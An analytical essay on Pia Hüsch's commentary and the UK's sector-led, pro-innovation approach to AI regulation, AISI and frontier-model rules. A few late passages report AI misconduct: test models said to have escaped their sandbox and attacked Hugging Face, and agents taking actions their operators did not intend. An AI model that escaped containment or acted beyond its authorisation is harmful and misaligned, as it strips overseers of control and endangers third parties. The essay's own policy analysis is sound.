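# Pia Hüsch on the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation

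## The UK model and Hüsch's writing on it

Pia Hüsch, an international lawyer by training, is a Research Fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, according to its staff list, *Cyber and Tech*. She works on cyber, technology and national security. RUSI's profile, *Dr Pia Hüsch*, says she wrote her doctorate on whether low-intensity cyber operations, in which states hack one another short of war, are lawful under the principles of sovereignty and non-intervention. AI also raises the question of how far existing law covers a new technology with security uses. According to 38 North's author page, *Pia Hüsch*, she now leads RUSI's research on disruptive technologies, including how security and geopolitics shape countries' technology policy.

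The UK's "pro-innovation approach" is the government's name for its 2023 decision to regulate AI through existing regulators and a set of principles without legal force, instead of through a new AI law. Hüsch appears never to have published a direct assessment of the white paper that announced it, so her view has to be assembled from other work. She gave evidence to MPs on 24 October 2023, which the Foreign Affairs Committee published as *Artificial Intelligence and diplomacy* (2023), but she did not mention the white paper. She wrote *What Does It Take to Be an AI Leader?* (2025), on national AI leadership, for a symposium on the EU and Japan, and the Istituto Affari Internazionali in Rome published it in August 2025. *UK National Security Advantage from Disruptive Technologies*, a RUSI paper she wrote with Natasha Buckley, recommends, among other things, keeping the UK's lead in AI safety.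 She has also written shorter commentaries for RUSI.

### How the 2023 white paper works

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023 as a white paper, a non-binding statement of what the government intends to do. Ministers wanted to regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying technology. A chatbot that sorts complaints for a clothes shop and one that helps to diagnose patients may run on the same model, but a mistake by the second can kill someone. *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* (Nuthi, 2023) describes the aim as rules in proportion to the risks of each sector's use of AI.

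Ministers then gave the regulators five principles to work from:

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and withstand attack throughout its life, and those responsible should keep checking its risks.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its results.
- Fairness: a system should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
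- Accountability and governance: somebody identifiable should oversee the system and answer for it.
- Contestability and redress: people whom a harmful decision affects should have a way to challenge it.

Existing regulators decide what these principles mean in their own fields, publish guidance, and use the powers Parliament has already given them. No new body enforces the principles. The regulators include the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, the Financial Conduct Authority, the medicines regulator, the competition and communications regulators, the Health and Safety Executive and the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

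If a bank used an AI model to decide who gets a loan, the financial regulator would ask whether the bank treats its customers properly. The ICO would ask whether it handles their personal data fairly and lawfully, and the equality regulator would ask whether the model puts groups such as women or disabled applicants at a disadvantage that the bank cannot justify. All three questions are about fairness, but the answers may not agree.

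The government deliberately kept the principles out of statute. It argued that rigid new duties could hold back innovation and that a law would struggle to keep pace with the technology, whereas a regulator can rewrite its guidance fairly quickly. But without a legal duty, a busy regulator can give AI the lowest priority. After a trial period, and when parliamentary time allowed, ministers expected to legislate for a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Regulators would then have to weigh the principles properly before making a decision, but the duty would not dictate the outcome. Ministers added that they would drop the idea if monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles anyway. Even with the duty, the framework would have placed no new legal obligation on companies.

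Because many regulators would be interpreting the same five principles, gaps and contradictions were likely, and the government took on "central functions" to deal with them. Officials would monitor how well the framework was working, help regulators interpret the principles consistently, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, and scan for new ones. They would also educate businesses and the public, keep the UK's approach compatible with other countries' rules, and support testbeds and a "sandbox", a supervised setting where firms can try out products with regulators at hand. The risk register is probably the most important of these functions, because two regulators might otherwise both miss a risk that falls between their remits.

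Early opinion of the model was mixed. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) thought that a sector-led model could produce rules well suited to their context. But they worried that a central government increasingly keen to promote innovation by weakening checks could undermine the regulators on whom the model depends. PoliticsHome reported that some industry figures and politicians criticised ministers for proposing no new legislation.

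### The February 2024 response

On 6 February 2024, ministers responded to the consultation on the white paper and kept the model. They asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. They also set aside £10 million to build up regulators' expertise, a small sum to share among all the regulators concerned. The money was part of a package of about £100 million, the largest part of which went to nine new hubs, PoliticsHome reported.

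The concession in the response concerned "highly capable general-purpose AI", meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks as well as or better than the most advanced models of the day. The 2023 framework is based on the assumption that every AI system has a use and every use has a regulator. But a company that trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it doesn't belong to any sector. If the model has a flaw, the banks, hospitals and schools that buy access all inherit it, and each regulator sees only the part of the problem that falls within its own remit.

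Ministers accepted that such models strain an approach based on context, and that every country would eventually need legislation once it understood the risks better. But they would consider binding rules for developers only if existing law could not deal with the risks and they lost confidence that all the relevant companies would honour their voluntary commitments. Any new rules would have to be narrow enough to avoid undue harm to innovation and competition. The law firm Bird & Bird observed in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that the Conservative government had no plans to legislate in the short term.

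### What "voluntary" leaves out

In a short 2025 survey of several countries, Hüsch wrote that the British approach initially "advanced five voluntary principles for regulation". In the white paper, the government addressed these principles to regulators, and they are voluntary in the sense that no law compels the ICO or the Financial Conduct Authority to apply them. Hüsch's wording is correct and sufficient for a survey of that length, but a reader new to the subject could easily mistake the principles for a code of conduct that AI companies may sign or ignore.

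Companies have to obey the ordinary law that those regulators enforce. In *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024), the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, described the UK as having soft-law principles for AI alongside binding regulation in fields such as data protection and online safety. For the most serious breaches of data protection law, the ICO can fine a company £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same law gives people safeguards when a machine alone takes a significant decision about them, including the right to contest it and to have a human intervene. These safeguards are very close to the white paper's fifth principle, but they are legally binding on companies.

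Equality law works in a similar way. An employer whose hiring software puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good justification can lose a discrimination case, even if nobody intended the result. Consumer law forbids businesses to mislead their customers, including through a chatbot. Hüsch told MPs in 2023 that data protection rules could already address some of the risks of AI.

Her word better fits the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Existing law mostly applies when someone uses a system and a person is harmed as a result. Very little of it requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release or to share the results with the government. The UK relied instead on promises from the companies and on the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it founded in November 2023 to test models but which has no regulatory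 powers.

### Labour's promise of binding rules

Before the general election of July 2024, Labour promised to change this. Its manifesto committed the party to "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, as the law firm Harbottle & Lewis recounted in *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*. Within weeks, the wording was weaker. In the King's Speech of 17 July, which set out the government's legislative plans, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers. The press had expected an AI bill, but Bird & Bird found none in the programme. Davies (2024) reported in *King's Speech* that the speech barely mentioned AI.

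The plan was fairly modest. According to *Part 1* of the law firm RPC's guide to UK AI regulation, it would have covered only the most advanced models and made companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding. It would have kept the sector-led system and added a layer of rules for developers that system does not cover. Observers expected a draft in late 2024, but none came, apparently because ministers wanted to stay closer to the more permissive US approach. In January 2025 the government responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for investment and growth, but said little about regulation beyond copyright. The law firm BCLP concluded that the frontier legislation appeared to have stalled.

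Hüsch's paper came out seven months later. She noted that Keir Starmer's government had announced it was pursuing binding regulation for frontier models, and added that what this entailed was ["still to be seen"](Hüsch).

 That was accurate and, if anything, generous. More than a year had passed since the King's Speech, and the government had published no draft.

By the autumn of 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was openly unenthusiastic about a bill. Narayan said at Labour's party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses human control, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright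 law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also does not apply to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain, which are the ones most British users have.

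Narayan sounded more worried in a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). He said that the government could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage the risks. He announced stronger cyber defences for government, a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents (systems that act on their own), and a review of how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might better protect essential services.

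A week later the government tabled an amendment to that bill. Telecompaper, in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, described it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the new clause as going much further, giving broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Smith is right, ministers were using a cyber security bill to seek a good part of the power that Labour had promised in 2024. How much of that power they would exercise depends on the detailed rules.

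MPs wanted more than this. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. These include having no statutory power to access models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to stop a dangerous system. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, also chaired the hearing at which Hüsch gave evidence three years earlier.

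The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the case for a frontier AI law in a BBC interview on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. He mainly feared that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models, and he doubted that any country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He said Britain relies instead on sector-by-sector oversight (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*). This is still the position of the 2023 white paper, nearly four years later, and Labour has not added the bill it promised.

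Reynolds's argument depends on a guess that companies would sooner withhold their models from Britain than submit to compulsory tests. Constantin cites a *Guardian* report that officials have a narrower version of this fear, that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain creates a new regulator. Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Nobody has yet tried this, so neither man can cite a case of a company leaving or staying.

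## Which risks to regulate, and whether voluntary promises suffice

Hüsch gave evidence to MPs eight days before the UK opened the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, when much of the public debate about AI was about whether it might wipe out humanity. Bob Seely, a Conservative member of the committee, brought up *The Terminator*, and Nick Boström, a philosopher who then ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, told him that increasingly powerful general AI would bring significant risks, including to human survival. Hüsch thought this emphasis was a mistake, but when Seely suggested that she feared Big Brother more than the Terminator, she said it was neither.

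### Present harms and existential risk

Her case, in the transcript that the Foreign Affairs Committee published, has four steps:

1. Recent discussion, including the preparations for the summit, has concentrated on existential risk.
2. Big tech companies have done a lot to foster this way of talking.
3. People who concentrate on it may overlook harms that are already here, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy, data theft, security risks, disinformation and manipulation.
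4. Current regulation, for example data protection law, can already address those harms.

Her argument supports the sector-led model, though she did not say so. If existing regulators can already deal with the most pressing harms, Parliament has no urgent need to pass an AI act.

The summit concentrated on frontier models. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the series that began at Bletchley aimed to improve the science on frontier risks, give leading companies a venue to present their safety frameworks, and encourage cooperation on risks that cross borders. These aims do not mention discrimination against women by hiring software. But extinction was only part of the agenda. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, delegates discussed unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI", the spread of AI through society, and misuse, including cyber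 attacks and the manipulation of information, which are close to items on Hüsch's list. *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* reports that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the summit, said beforehand that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk "right now".

Concern about catastrophic risks also probably doesn't displace concern about present harms. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation, dates concern in the UK about catastrophic risks to around 2012, yet the regulatory discussion of that time was about bias and discrimination. Much of Boström's own evidence was about present dangers. He told Seely that a dictator could use AI to find pockets of resistance in people's private messages, and that a campaign with enough data could already write a different message for every voter.

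February 2025 provides a rough test of the effect Hüsch described. At the Paris summit, the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. That same week the UK government announced that its renamed AI Security Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as reported in Invezz's *Lockstep with US?* (2025). If talk of extinction had been crowding out bias, bias should have gained attention once politicians lost interest in extinction. It seems to have lost attention too, mostly to growth and national security. The new American president makes the comparison less reliable, but I would still expect to see some sign of the effect, and there isn't much.

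Her point about the companies is partly right, since the heads of several AI firms have warned of existential risk. But a company can have a commercial motive for saying something true, and people with no such motive have given the same warning. In 2026 Hüsch's own institute, RUSI, published *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary by a former Defence Secretary. He compared the threat to nuclear war and wanted the government to prohibit superintelligence, a ban that companies trying to build it would be unlikely to lobby for.

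MPs on another committee, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, advised the government in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) to concentrate on "the here and now" without ignoring existential risk. They put present risks first, as Hüsch does, but more cautiously, without her claim that one concern must come at the expense of the other.

### What existing law can reach

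Hüsch's claim that current law can address present harms matters more for policy than her view of the summit. Roberts and colleagues give examples that support it. The College of Policing, for instance, wrote national guidance without waiting for a new statute, on how police forces in England and Wales can comply with data protection and human rights law when they use live facial recognition. But guidance can't protect people better than the legislation it is based on.

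It also requires a regulator to act. Hüsch listed bias first, but Roberts and colleagues found that the equality regulator produced no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021. They cite a report by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, that found "significant readiness gaps" among regulators. Government salaries make it hard to hire people who could close these gaps. The science committee raised a similar worry about Ofcom, the communications regulator, which had to work out its response to AI while taking on many new duties under the Online Safety Act. The committee called the £10 million that ministers had set aside for regulators "clearly insufficient".

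The law Hüsch relied on was also changing. When she spoke, a bill before Parliament would have required the ICO to seek government approval for its codes of practice and to consider growth and innovation alongside data protection. Roberts and colleagues thought this would let ministers step in whenever the ICO was not "pro-innovation" enough. The bill fell at the 2024 election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept a duty to consider innovation.

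There are also gaps between regulators. General-purpose AI "does not respect the boundaries of traditional regulators", the consultant Louise McCormack said in Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap*. Roberts and colleagues add that if regulators interpret the principles differently, businesses may look for the interpretation that is easiest to satisfy. Oxford researchers warned in the Responsible Technology Institute's *AI Governance* that a lack of clarity could overburden individual sectors and undermine public trust.

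Someone who suffers harm may also struggle to get a remedy. A rejected job applicant first has to find out that software made the decision, and then work out whether to blame the employer, the company that sold the software or the developer of the model. In the white paper, ministers admitted that they did not yet know how to divide responsibility along that chain. Remedies are even harder to get when many people each suffer a small loss, because few of them will go to court alone. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped a data protection claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users, because the claimant had not shown what damage each of them had suffered.

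This does not mean the UK needs a single AI law. Asress Gikay, a legal scholar, prefers the sector-led model to the EU's approach, but he argued in Brunel University London's *UK should avoid EU-style AI regulation* that principles without statutory force take "flexibility to the extreme". He wants a central authority with legal powers to coordinate enforcement. Roberts and colleagues would have put the principles into law immediately and funded a proper central function to support the regulators.

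Hüsch's view that the risks on her list "can already be addressed" is about right for privacy and for much discrimination, at least on paper, but too generous for disinformation, the weakest item. Data protection law controls what organisations do with information about people, and a false story about a bank collapse may contain no such information. The Online Safety Act, which became law two days after the hearing, deals mainly with illegal content and the protection of children, and most falsehoods that adults read online are legal.

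### Social media and voluntary promises

Brendan O'Hara, a Scottish National Party MP, asked whether governments were about to repeat with AI the mistakes they had made with social media. Hüsch said yes. Governments had largely left the platforms alone in their early years, and disinformation was one of the consequences. The companies had since dismissed the integrity teams that might have tried to counter it. Now the same companies were offering voluntary commitments and advising governments to hold back, and she saw "a certain irony" in taking that advice.

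The comparison fits Google and Meta better than OpenAI and Anthropic, which had never run a social network when she spoke. She also did not show that early regulation would have prevented much disinformation, a good deal of which comes from politicians and foreign states. Her argument doesn't depend on that claim, though, because a voluntary safety team costs money and a company can close it when priorities change. Roberts and colleagues had made the same observation five months earlier about large technology companies and their ethics teams. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would cut safety features on its platforms, a decision in which British ministers had no say. Raconteur's *What do Trump's $500bn Stargate initiative and regulatory cuts mean for AI* called it an apparent concession to Donald Trump.

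Hüsch told one MP that current law could deal with the harms of AI, and another that governments should be wary of relying on the industry's voluntary promises. The two answers are compatible if the first was about how people use AI and the second about how developers build and test models, a distinction UK policy also makes. On this reading, someone could leave the bank's loan software to the financial regulator and still want binding rules for the company that trained the model.

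I think this is the most sensible way to read her, but she did not make the distinction herself, and it doesn't resolve every difficulty. She listed disinformation among the harms that current regulation can address, then blamed a lack of regulation for disinformation on social media. Both remarks are about use, so separating uses from models doesn't reconcile them. Perhaps she meant that the law had caught up since the early days of the platforms. These were short spoken answers to different MPs, and it would be unfair to read them as strictly as legislation, but anyone who cites her in support of the sector-led model should also cite what she told O'Hara.

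### Boström's case for testing before release

Boström worried about harms that no regulator can put right afterwards. He proposed testing the next generation of language models before their wide release to see whether they help people produce biological weapons or commit crimes such as hacking. Developers would have to show that a model resists such uses or has adequate safeguards.

Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime in the UK, so existing law covers it in a narrow sense. But that law works mainly by punishing offenders, which does little good once an epidemic has begun. Hüsch's reliance on existing law is reasonable when a bank discriminates, because the bank can compensate its customers and change its software, but it plainly isn't reasonable for the kind of harm Boström describes.

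Boström also argued against leaving the tests to goodwill. The leading laboratories were keen on testing, he said, but a regime is "only as strong as the least scrupulous" of the developers. Hüsch distrusted promises because of how the big companies had behaved, whereas Boström was prepared to believe those companies but worried about everybody else. Both arguments lead towards binding rules for developers. Hüsch did not respond to Boström's proposal at the hearing, so her view of compulsory testing is unknown.

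Governments have mostly adopted the tests but kept them voluntary. By May 2024, AISI was reportedly struggling to get access to companies' future models, which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called a major concern if true. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). That order is also voluntary, so the least scrupulous developers can decline.

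### Cyber attacks and the line between present and future

Hüsch put data theft and security risks among the present harms, and said AI might change the "scope, scale and tempo" of things already happening. That view has held up well. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, used almost the same terms in *A Mythos moment?* (2026), writing that frontier models increase the speed, scale and complexity of cyber attacks. The models also help defenders, but the costs may favour attackers. A guest commentary for RUSI cites a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed most human professionals at some kinds of authorised break-in on a live company network.

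But these risks have become much harder to sort into present and future. If criminals use a frontier model to steal a hospital's records, the patients suffer a familiar harm. The ICO can ask whether the hospital protected its data properly, but it has no general power to ask whether the developer should have released the model.

CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes an even more awkward case from 2026. New cybersecurity models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The UK's main hacking offence requires a person who knowingly seeks access without permission, and it is hard to identify one here because nobody had set out to attack the company. Boström's proposal would not have prevented the attack either, because the attack happened during the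 testing. Rules for this kind of accident would have to cover how developers contain and monitor models in-house, long before the models have customers or are used in a particular sector. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* complained that regulators had flagged such risks almost six months earlier and that no regulatory framework was on the horizon.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cause a different problem. A developer can promise to monitor its users or withdraw a dangerous product, but it can't keep that promise once copies are on other people's computers. George Balston made this point in RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* in September 2026. He cited a Google report on criminals who were preparing a mass attack with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, which AI had probably helped to develop. He wants the government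 to clarify how its existing investigatory powers apply, which is close to Hüsch's position in 2023. That would help the police catch offenders, but the developer still couldn't recall the model, so any test of its dangerous abilities has to come before release.

### What Hüsch kept and what she dropped

Hüsch still distrusted voluntary arrangements in August 2025, when she wrote in a paper on AI leadership that the voluntary principles promoted under Japanese leadership were "fragile" without binding commitments, because they could give way to economic and national pressures. She was writing about diplomacy and did not apply the point to promises by companies in the UK, but companies face economic pressure at least as often as governments do. In the same paper, she made a practical argument for regulation that she had not made to MPs, which was that testing and strict safety requirements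 may give the public the confidence to use AI.

Hüsch's later papers largely leave out the present harms she had listed. Bias, privacy and disinformation do not appear in the August paper, which is about how countries compete. Her October paper with Natasha Buckley, on national security, looks at the UK's assets and dependencies. This change may reflect her commissions more than her opinions, and she does not seem to have withdrawn anything she said in 2023.

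In September 2025, big American technology companies promised to invest more than £30 billion in British AI infrastructure. Hüsch and Sophie Williams-Dunning pointed out in RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?* that these companies had lobbied against the UK's online safety law. Hüsch had warned MPs in 2023 against taking the companies' advice on regulation. Now she and Williams-Dunning feared that the government might need their money too much to refuse it, and said it was unclear what the companies had received in return.

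## The AI Safety Institute and the shift from safety to growth

When Hüsch appeared before MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee in October 2023, the AI Safety Institute was still a rumour. Liam Byrne asked the witnesses whether the world needed a global hub for AI regulation and whether the coming summit might be a step towards one. Hüsch said she would welcome an international body but did not think it mattered much whether this was the rumoured institute or another forum. She asked governments to fund and staff existing groups instead of "adding to already full calendars".

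Rishi Sunak announced the institute two days later. AISI is a national research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not the kind of body she and Byrne had been discussing. Her worry about duplicated meetings hardly applies to it, since no international forum was testing frontier models.

Her other point, that resources are limited, applies better. The government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became AISI, ten times what it later set aside for all the regulators. Anyone who agreed with Hüsch that bias and privacy were the urgent problems could reasonably have wanted more of that money to go to the regulators who deal with them.

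By August 2025 Hüsch was describing the UK as a middle power that leads on AI safety work. A month later, in their RUSI commentary, she and Sophie Williams-Dunning counted "thought leadership in AI safety and security work" among the country's strengths. Much of that reputation comes from AISI. Hüsch had expected less of the institute in 2023, though she had not opposed it.

### What AISI can and cannot do

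AISI tests models, researches how to make them safe, and advises the government. Developers give it access to a model, ideally before release. Researchers then give the model tasks that test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and try to get past its safeguards. They report what they found to the developer, which may fix the problems and then decides whether to release the model.

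AISI cannot license a model, fine a developer, block a release or require a company to give it access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it depends on companies' goodwill for access. If a company refused, AISI would have to wait for the release and use the model like any other customer.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

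The Labour government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, wrote its 50 recommendations, and the government accepted 48 in full and two in part, according to the law firm Bird & Bird in *What is the impact of the new "AI Opportunities Action Plan" on UK AI regulation?* The recommendations included a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity, a National Data Library, and "AI Growth Zones" where data centres would get faster planning permission and their own energy connections. The plan says Britain should be "the best state partner" to the companies building frontier AI.

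In a statement in The Digital Insider's *UK Government signs off sweeping AI action plan*, Hüsch said the plan made economic growth the top priority and moved the focus away from the previous government's priorities of safety and regulation. She welcomed the spending on computing power and data, but told ministers not to forget the risks of AI or the international partnerships it would need. In a RUSI commentary that month, she and Natasha Buckley wrote that the plan was ambitious but contained little on safety and national security.

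"Quiet" is a fair word. The plan did recommend that the government continue to support and expand AISI, and it argued that regulation and safety could promote growth. But Just Security, an American law and policy site, found that these parts lacked detail and were repeatedly in tension with the priority on innovation.

Hüsch was too kind to the Conservatives about regulation. They had planned no AI law either, so Labour did not have much of a regulatory programme to abandon. What ministers wanted from the regulators changed more. Bird & Bird thought the plan's most noteworthy effect was to move regulators from regulating AI to promoting it. Clifford wanted each regulator to report annually on how it had enabled innovation and growth through AI.

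This complicates Hüsch's reliance on existing law in 2023. The plan did not change the Information Commissioner's Office's powers, but a regulator that must account for its contribution to growth every year may hesitate to open a difficult case against a promising British company.

A week after the plan came out, Donald Trump took office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. Hüsch told Raconteur that this had a "large symbolic impact". She expected the US to heavily or even completely cut funding for its own AI safety institute, and thought China might fill the vacuum if the US and the UK both became less vocal about safety. She predicted that Britain would keep up its safety efforts "to a certain degree".

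Hüsch was right about Britain. The US administration renamed its institute in June 2025 but did not close it, and the two governments still work together. AISI began evaluating a new generation of models in autumn 2026 after working with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

### The new name

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks with serious security consequences, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Its remit would no longer include bias or freedom of speech. AISI was founded to study bias, among other social harms, and bias was the first risk on the list Hüsch gave MPs.

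Regulators can still act on bias, but only after somebody uses a system. Suppose a general-purpose model tends to rank women's CVs below men's. AISI could have checked the model for this once, before hundreds of employers bought software built on it. Now the equality regulator has to find the problem one employer at a time.

There is still a decent case for the change. University researchers can measure bias with an ordinary account after a model is on sale, and the company can usually correct it. Far fewer people can safely test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and they need to do so before release. If AISI could not cover everything, it was probably right to give up bias, provided that the regulators had the money to take over that work, but MPs had already judged that they did not.

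### American money and the freedom to regulate

In September 2025, during Trump's second state visit, the UK and the US agreed the Tech Prosperity Deal. Microsoft promised £22 billion, Nvidia £11 billion, and Google £5 billion for a data centre in Hertfordshire. Hüsch and Williams-Dunning called the investment a success because it would help keep Britain in the AI race without Chinese money. But they asked who would benefit most, and what the country might give up on AI safety, taxes and national resilience.

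Their questions imply that Britain cannot pay for its AI plans without American companies, that these companies dislike some British rules and taxes, and that the government will therefore hesitate to regulate them.

In *Pia Hüsch responds to UK AI infrastructure investments*, Hüsch wrote that without US funding the UK "cannot fulfil its own tech ambitions". Most of the £14 billion that companies pledged when the Action Plan came out was American, with over £12 billion from Vantage Data Centers. British technology firms also struggle to find enough capital at home to grow, which is partly why so many end up with foreign owners. Hüsch and Williams-Dunning call DeepMind, which Google bought for £400 million in 2014, one of the most painful examples. Keir Starmer said in the *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* that ministers were unlocking investment from pension funds and insurers,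 but that will take time.

The companies' demands are less uniform, and their grievances include online safety law and tax. Hüsch and Williams-Dunning say that the companies have avoided British taxes, and that Trump has suggested tariffs on countries that tax American digital services. They put revenue from the "Digital Services Act" at £4.4–5.2 billion over this government's term, but that act is an EU law. They presumably meant the UK's Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on the revenues of large search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces.

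They give no example of an investor objecting to AI safety tests. Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, told MPs in November 2026 that some people in the leading laboratories thought governments needed to intervene, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. A company risks nothing by saying this in private, and it may still object to a particular bill. But a government that wants to tax Google's revenues can expect more resistance than one that wants to test Google's models.

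The claim that the money buys regulatory restraint is the hardest to establish. In the memorandum behind the deal, the two governments promise to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", according to Hogan Lovells' *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025). Britain had called its own policy "pro-innovation" since 2023, so the phrase is weak evidence of a concession. A commentator in Verdict expected the UK to make some trade-offs for American investment but not to change its online safety rules. A more pessimistic article in Just Security predicted that Britain would become more beholden to American firms and less able to shape the technology it builds on. But it called this loss of sovereignty "not irreversible".

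In December 2025, American officials paused work on the deal, reportedly because Britain would not give way on issues including the digital tax and food standards. So Washington was willing to use the deal as leverage, as Hüsch and Williams-Dunning had feared, but Britain still had the tax three months after the state visit. In October 2026, the government proposed its amendment to the cyber bill, which on Smith's reading would let ministers penalise American AI companies that refused an inspection. The proposal is evidence that the government had not given up its freedom to regulate in return for the deal.

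Dependence does seem to restrain ministers, but Reynolds mainly feared losing access to American models, whereas Hüsch and Williams-Dunning were writing about capital. Britain might in time find capital elsewhere, but it has no frontier model of its own to use instead of the American ones.

It is uncertain how much access Britain would lose if it passed a law. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. But the UK had no AI law and some releases were still delayed or withheld there, while the EU, with the most extensive AI law of the three, had a rate only four percentage points higher. These figures give little reason to think that a narrow testing law would cut Britain off, although a company could react more strongly to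 compulsory inspection than to the EU's rules.

### The government's reply

Ministers deny that they chose growth over safety. They argue that AI will make the country richer only if people trust it enough to use it. The AI minister told Parliament that seizing the opportunity required "confidence in and understanding of the technology itself" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Hüsch made much the same argument for regulation in August 2025.

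Labour ministers can also point out that they kept AISI and funded it. The Spectator Australia, which is critical of Labour, said in *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026) that Starmer had "poured resources into" the institute.

The argument from trust is sound, but it supports a wider range of safety work than the government has funded through AISI. A job applicant who distrusts hiring software is probably worried about unfair treatment, and testing whether AI models can help someone make biological weapons will not reassure her. AISI's work mainly reassures ministers, security officials and the AI companies. Ordinary users' trust depends more on the regulators, whom the government was encouraging to promote growth.

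### AISI's work in 2026

AISI's safety work did not shrink under Labour. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. They also say it has brought leading technical talent into government for lower salaries than the private sector pays, and that safety organisations around the world use its testing tools. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

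In its most striking result of the year, on cyber attacks, AISI reported in May that frontier models were improving quickly. Since late 2024, the longest hacking tasks they could dependably finish had become twice as long every five months. At that rate, if models could complete one-hour tasks, their successors a year later could complete tasks of more than five hours. Narayan told Parliament that the most recent models had substantially exceeded this trend.

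He also described several incidents over the summer in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. OpenAI and Anthropic reported some of them, and AISI reported one of its own. An institute that tests dangerous systems can evidently have accidents with them too, and it needs outside scrutiny for the same reasons the companies do.

On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who published their warning the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), they said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls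 for global action* (2026) reported that AISI also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs and credited Sunak with founding the institute. He then proposed four international "guardrails": human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. AISI is to draft standards for the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, including the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but not how much of this would go to AISI.

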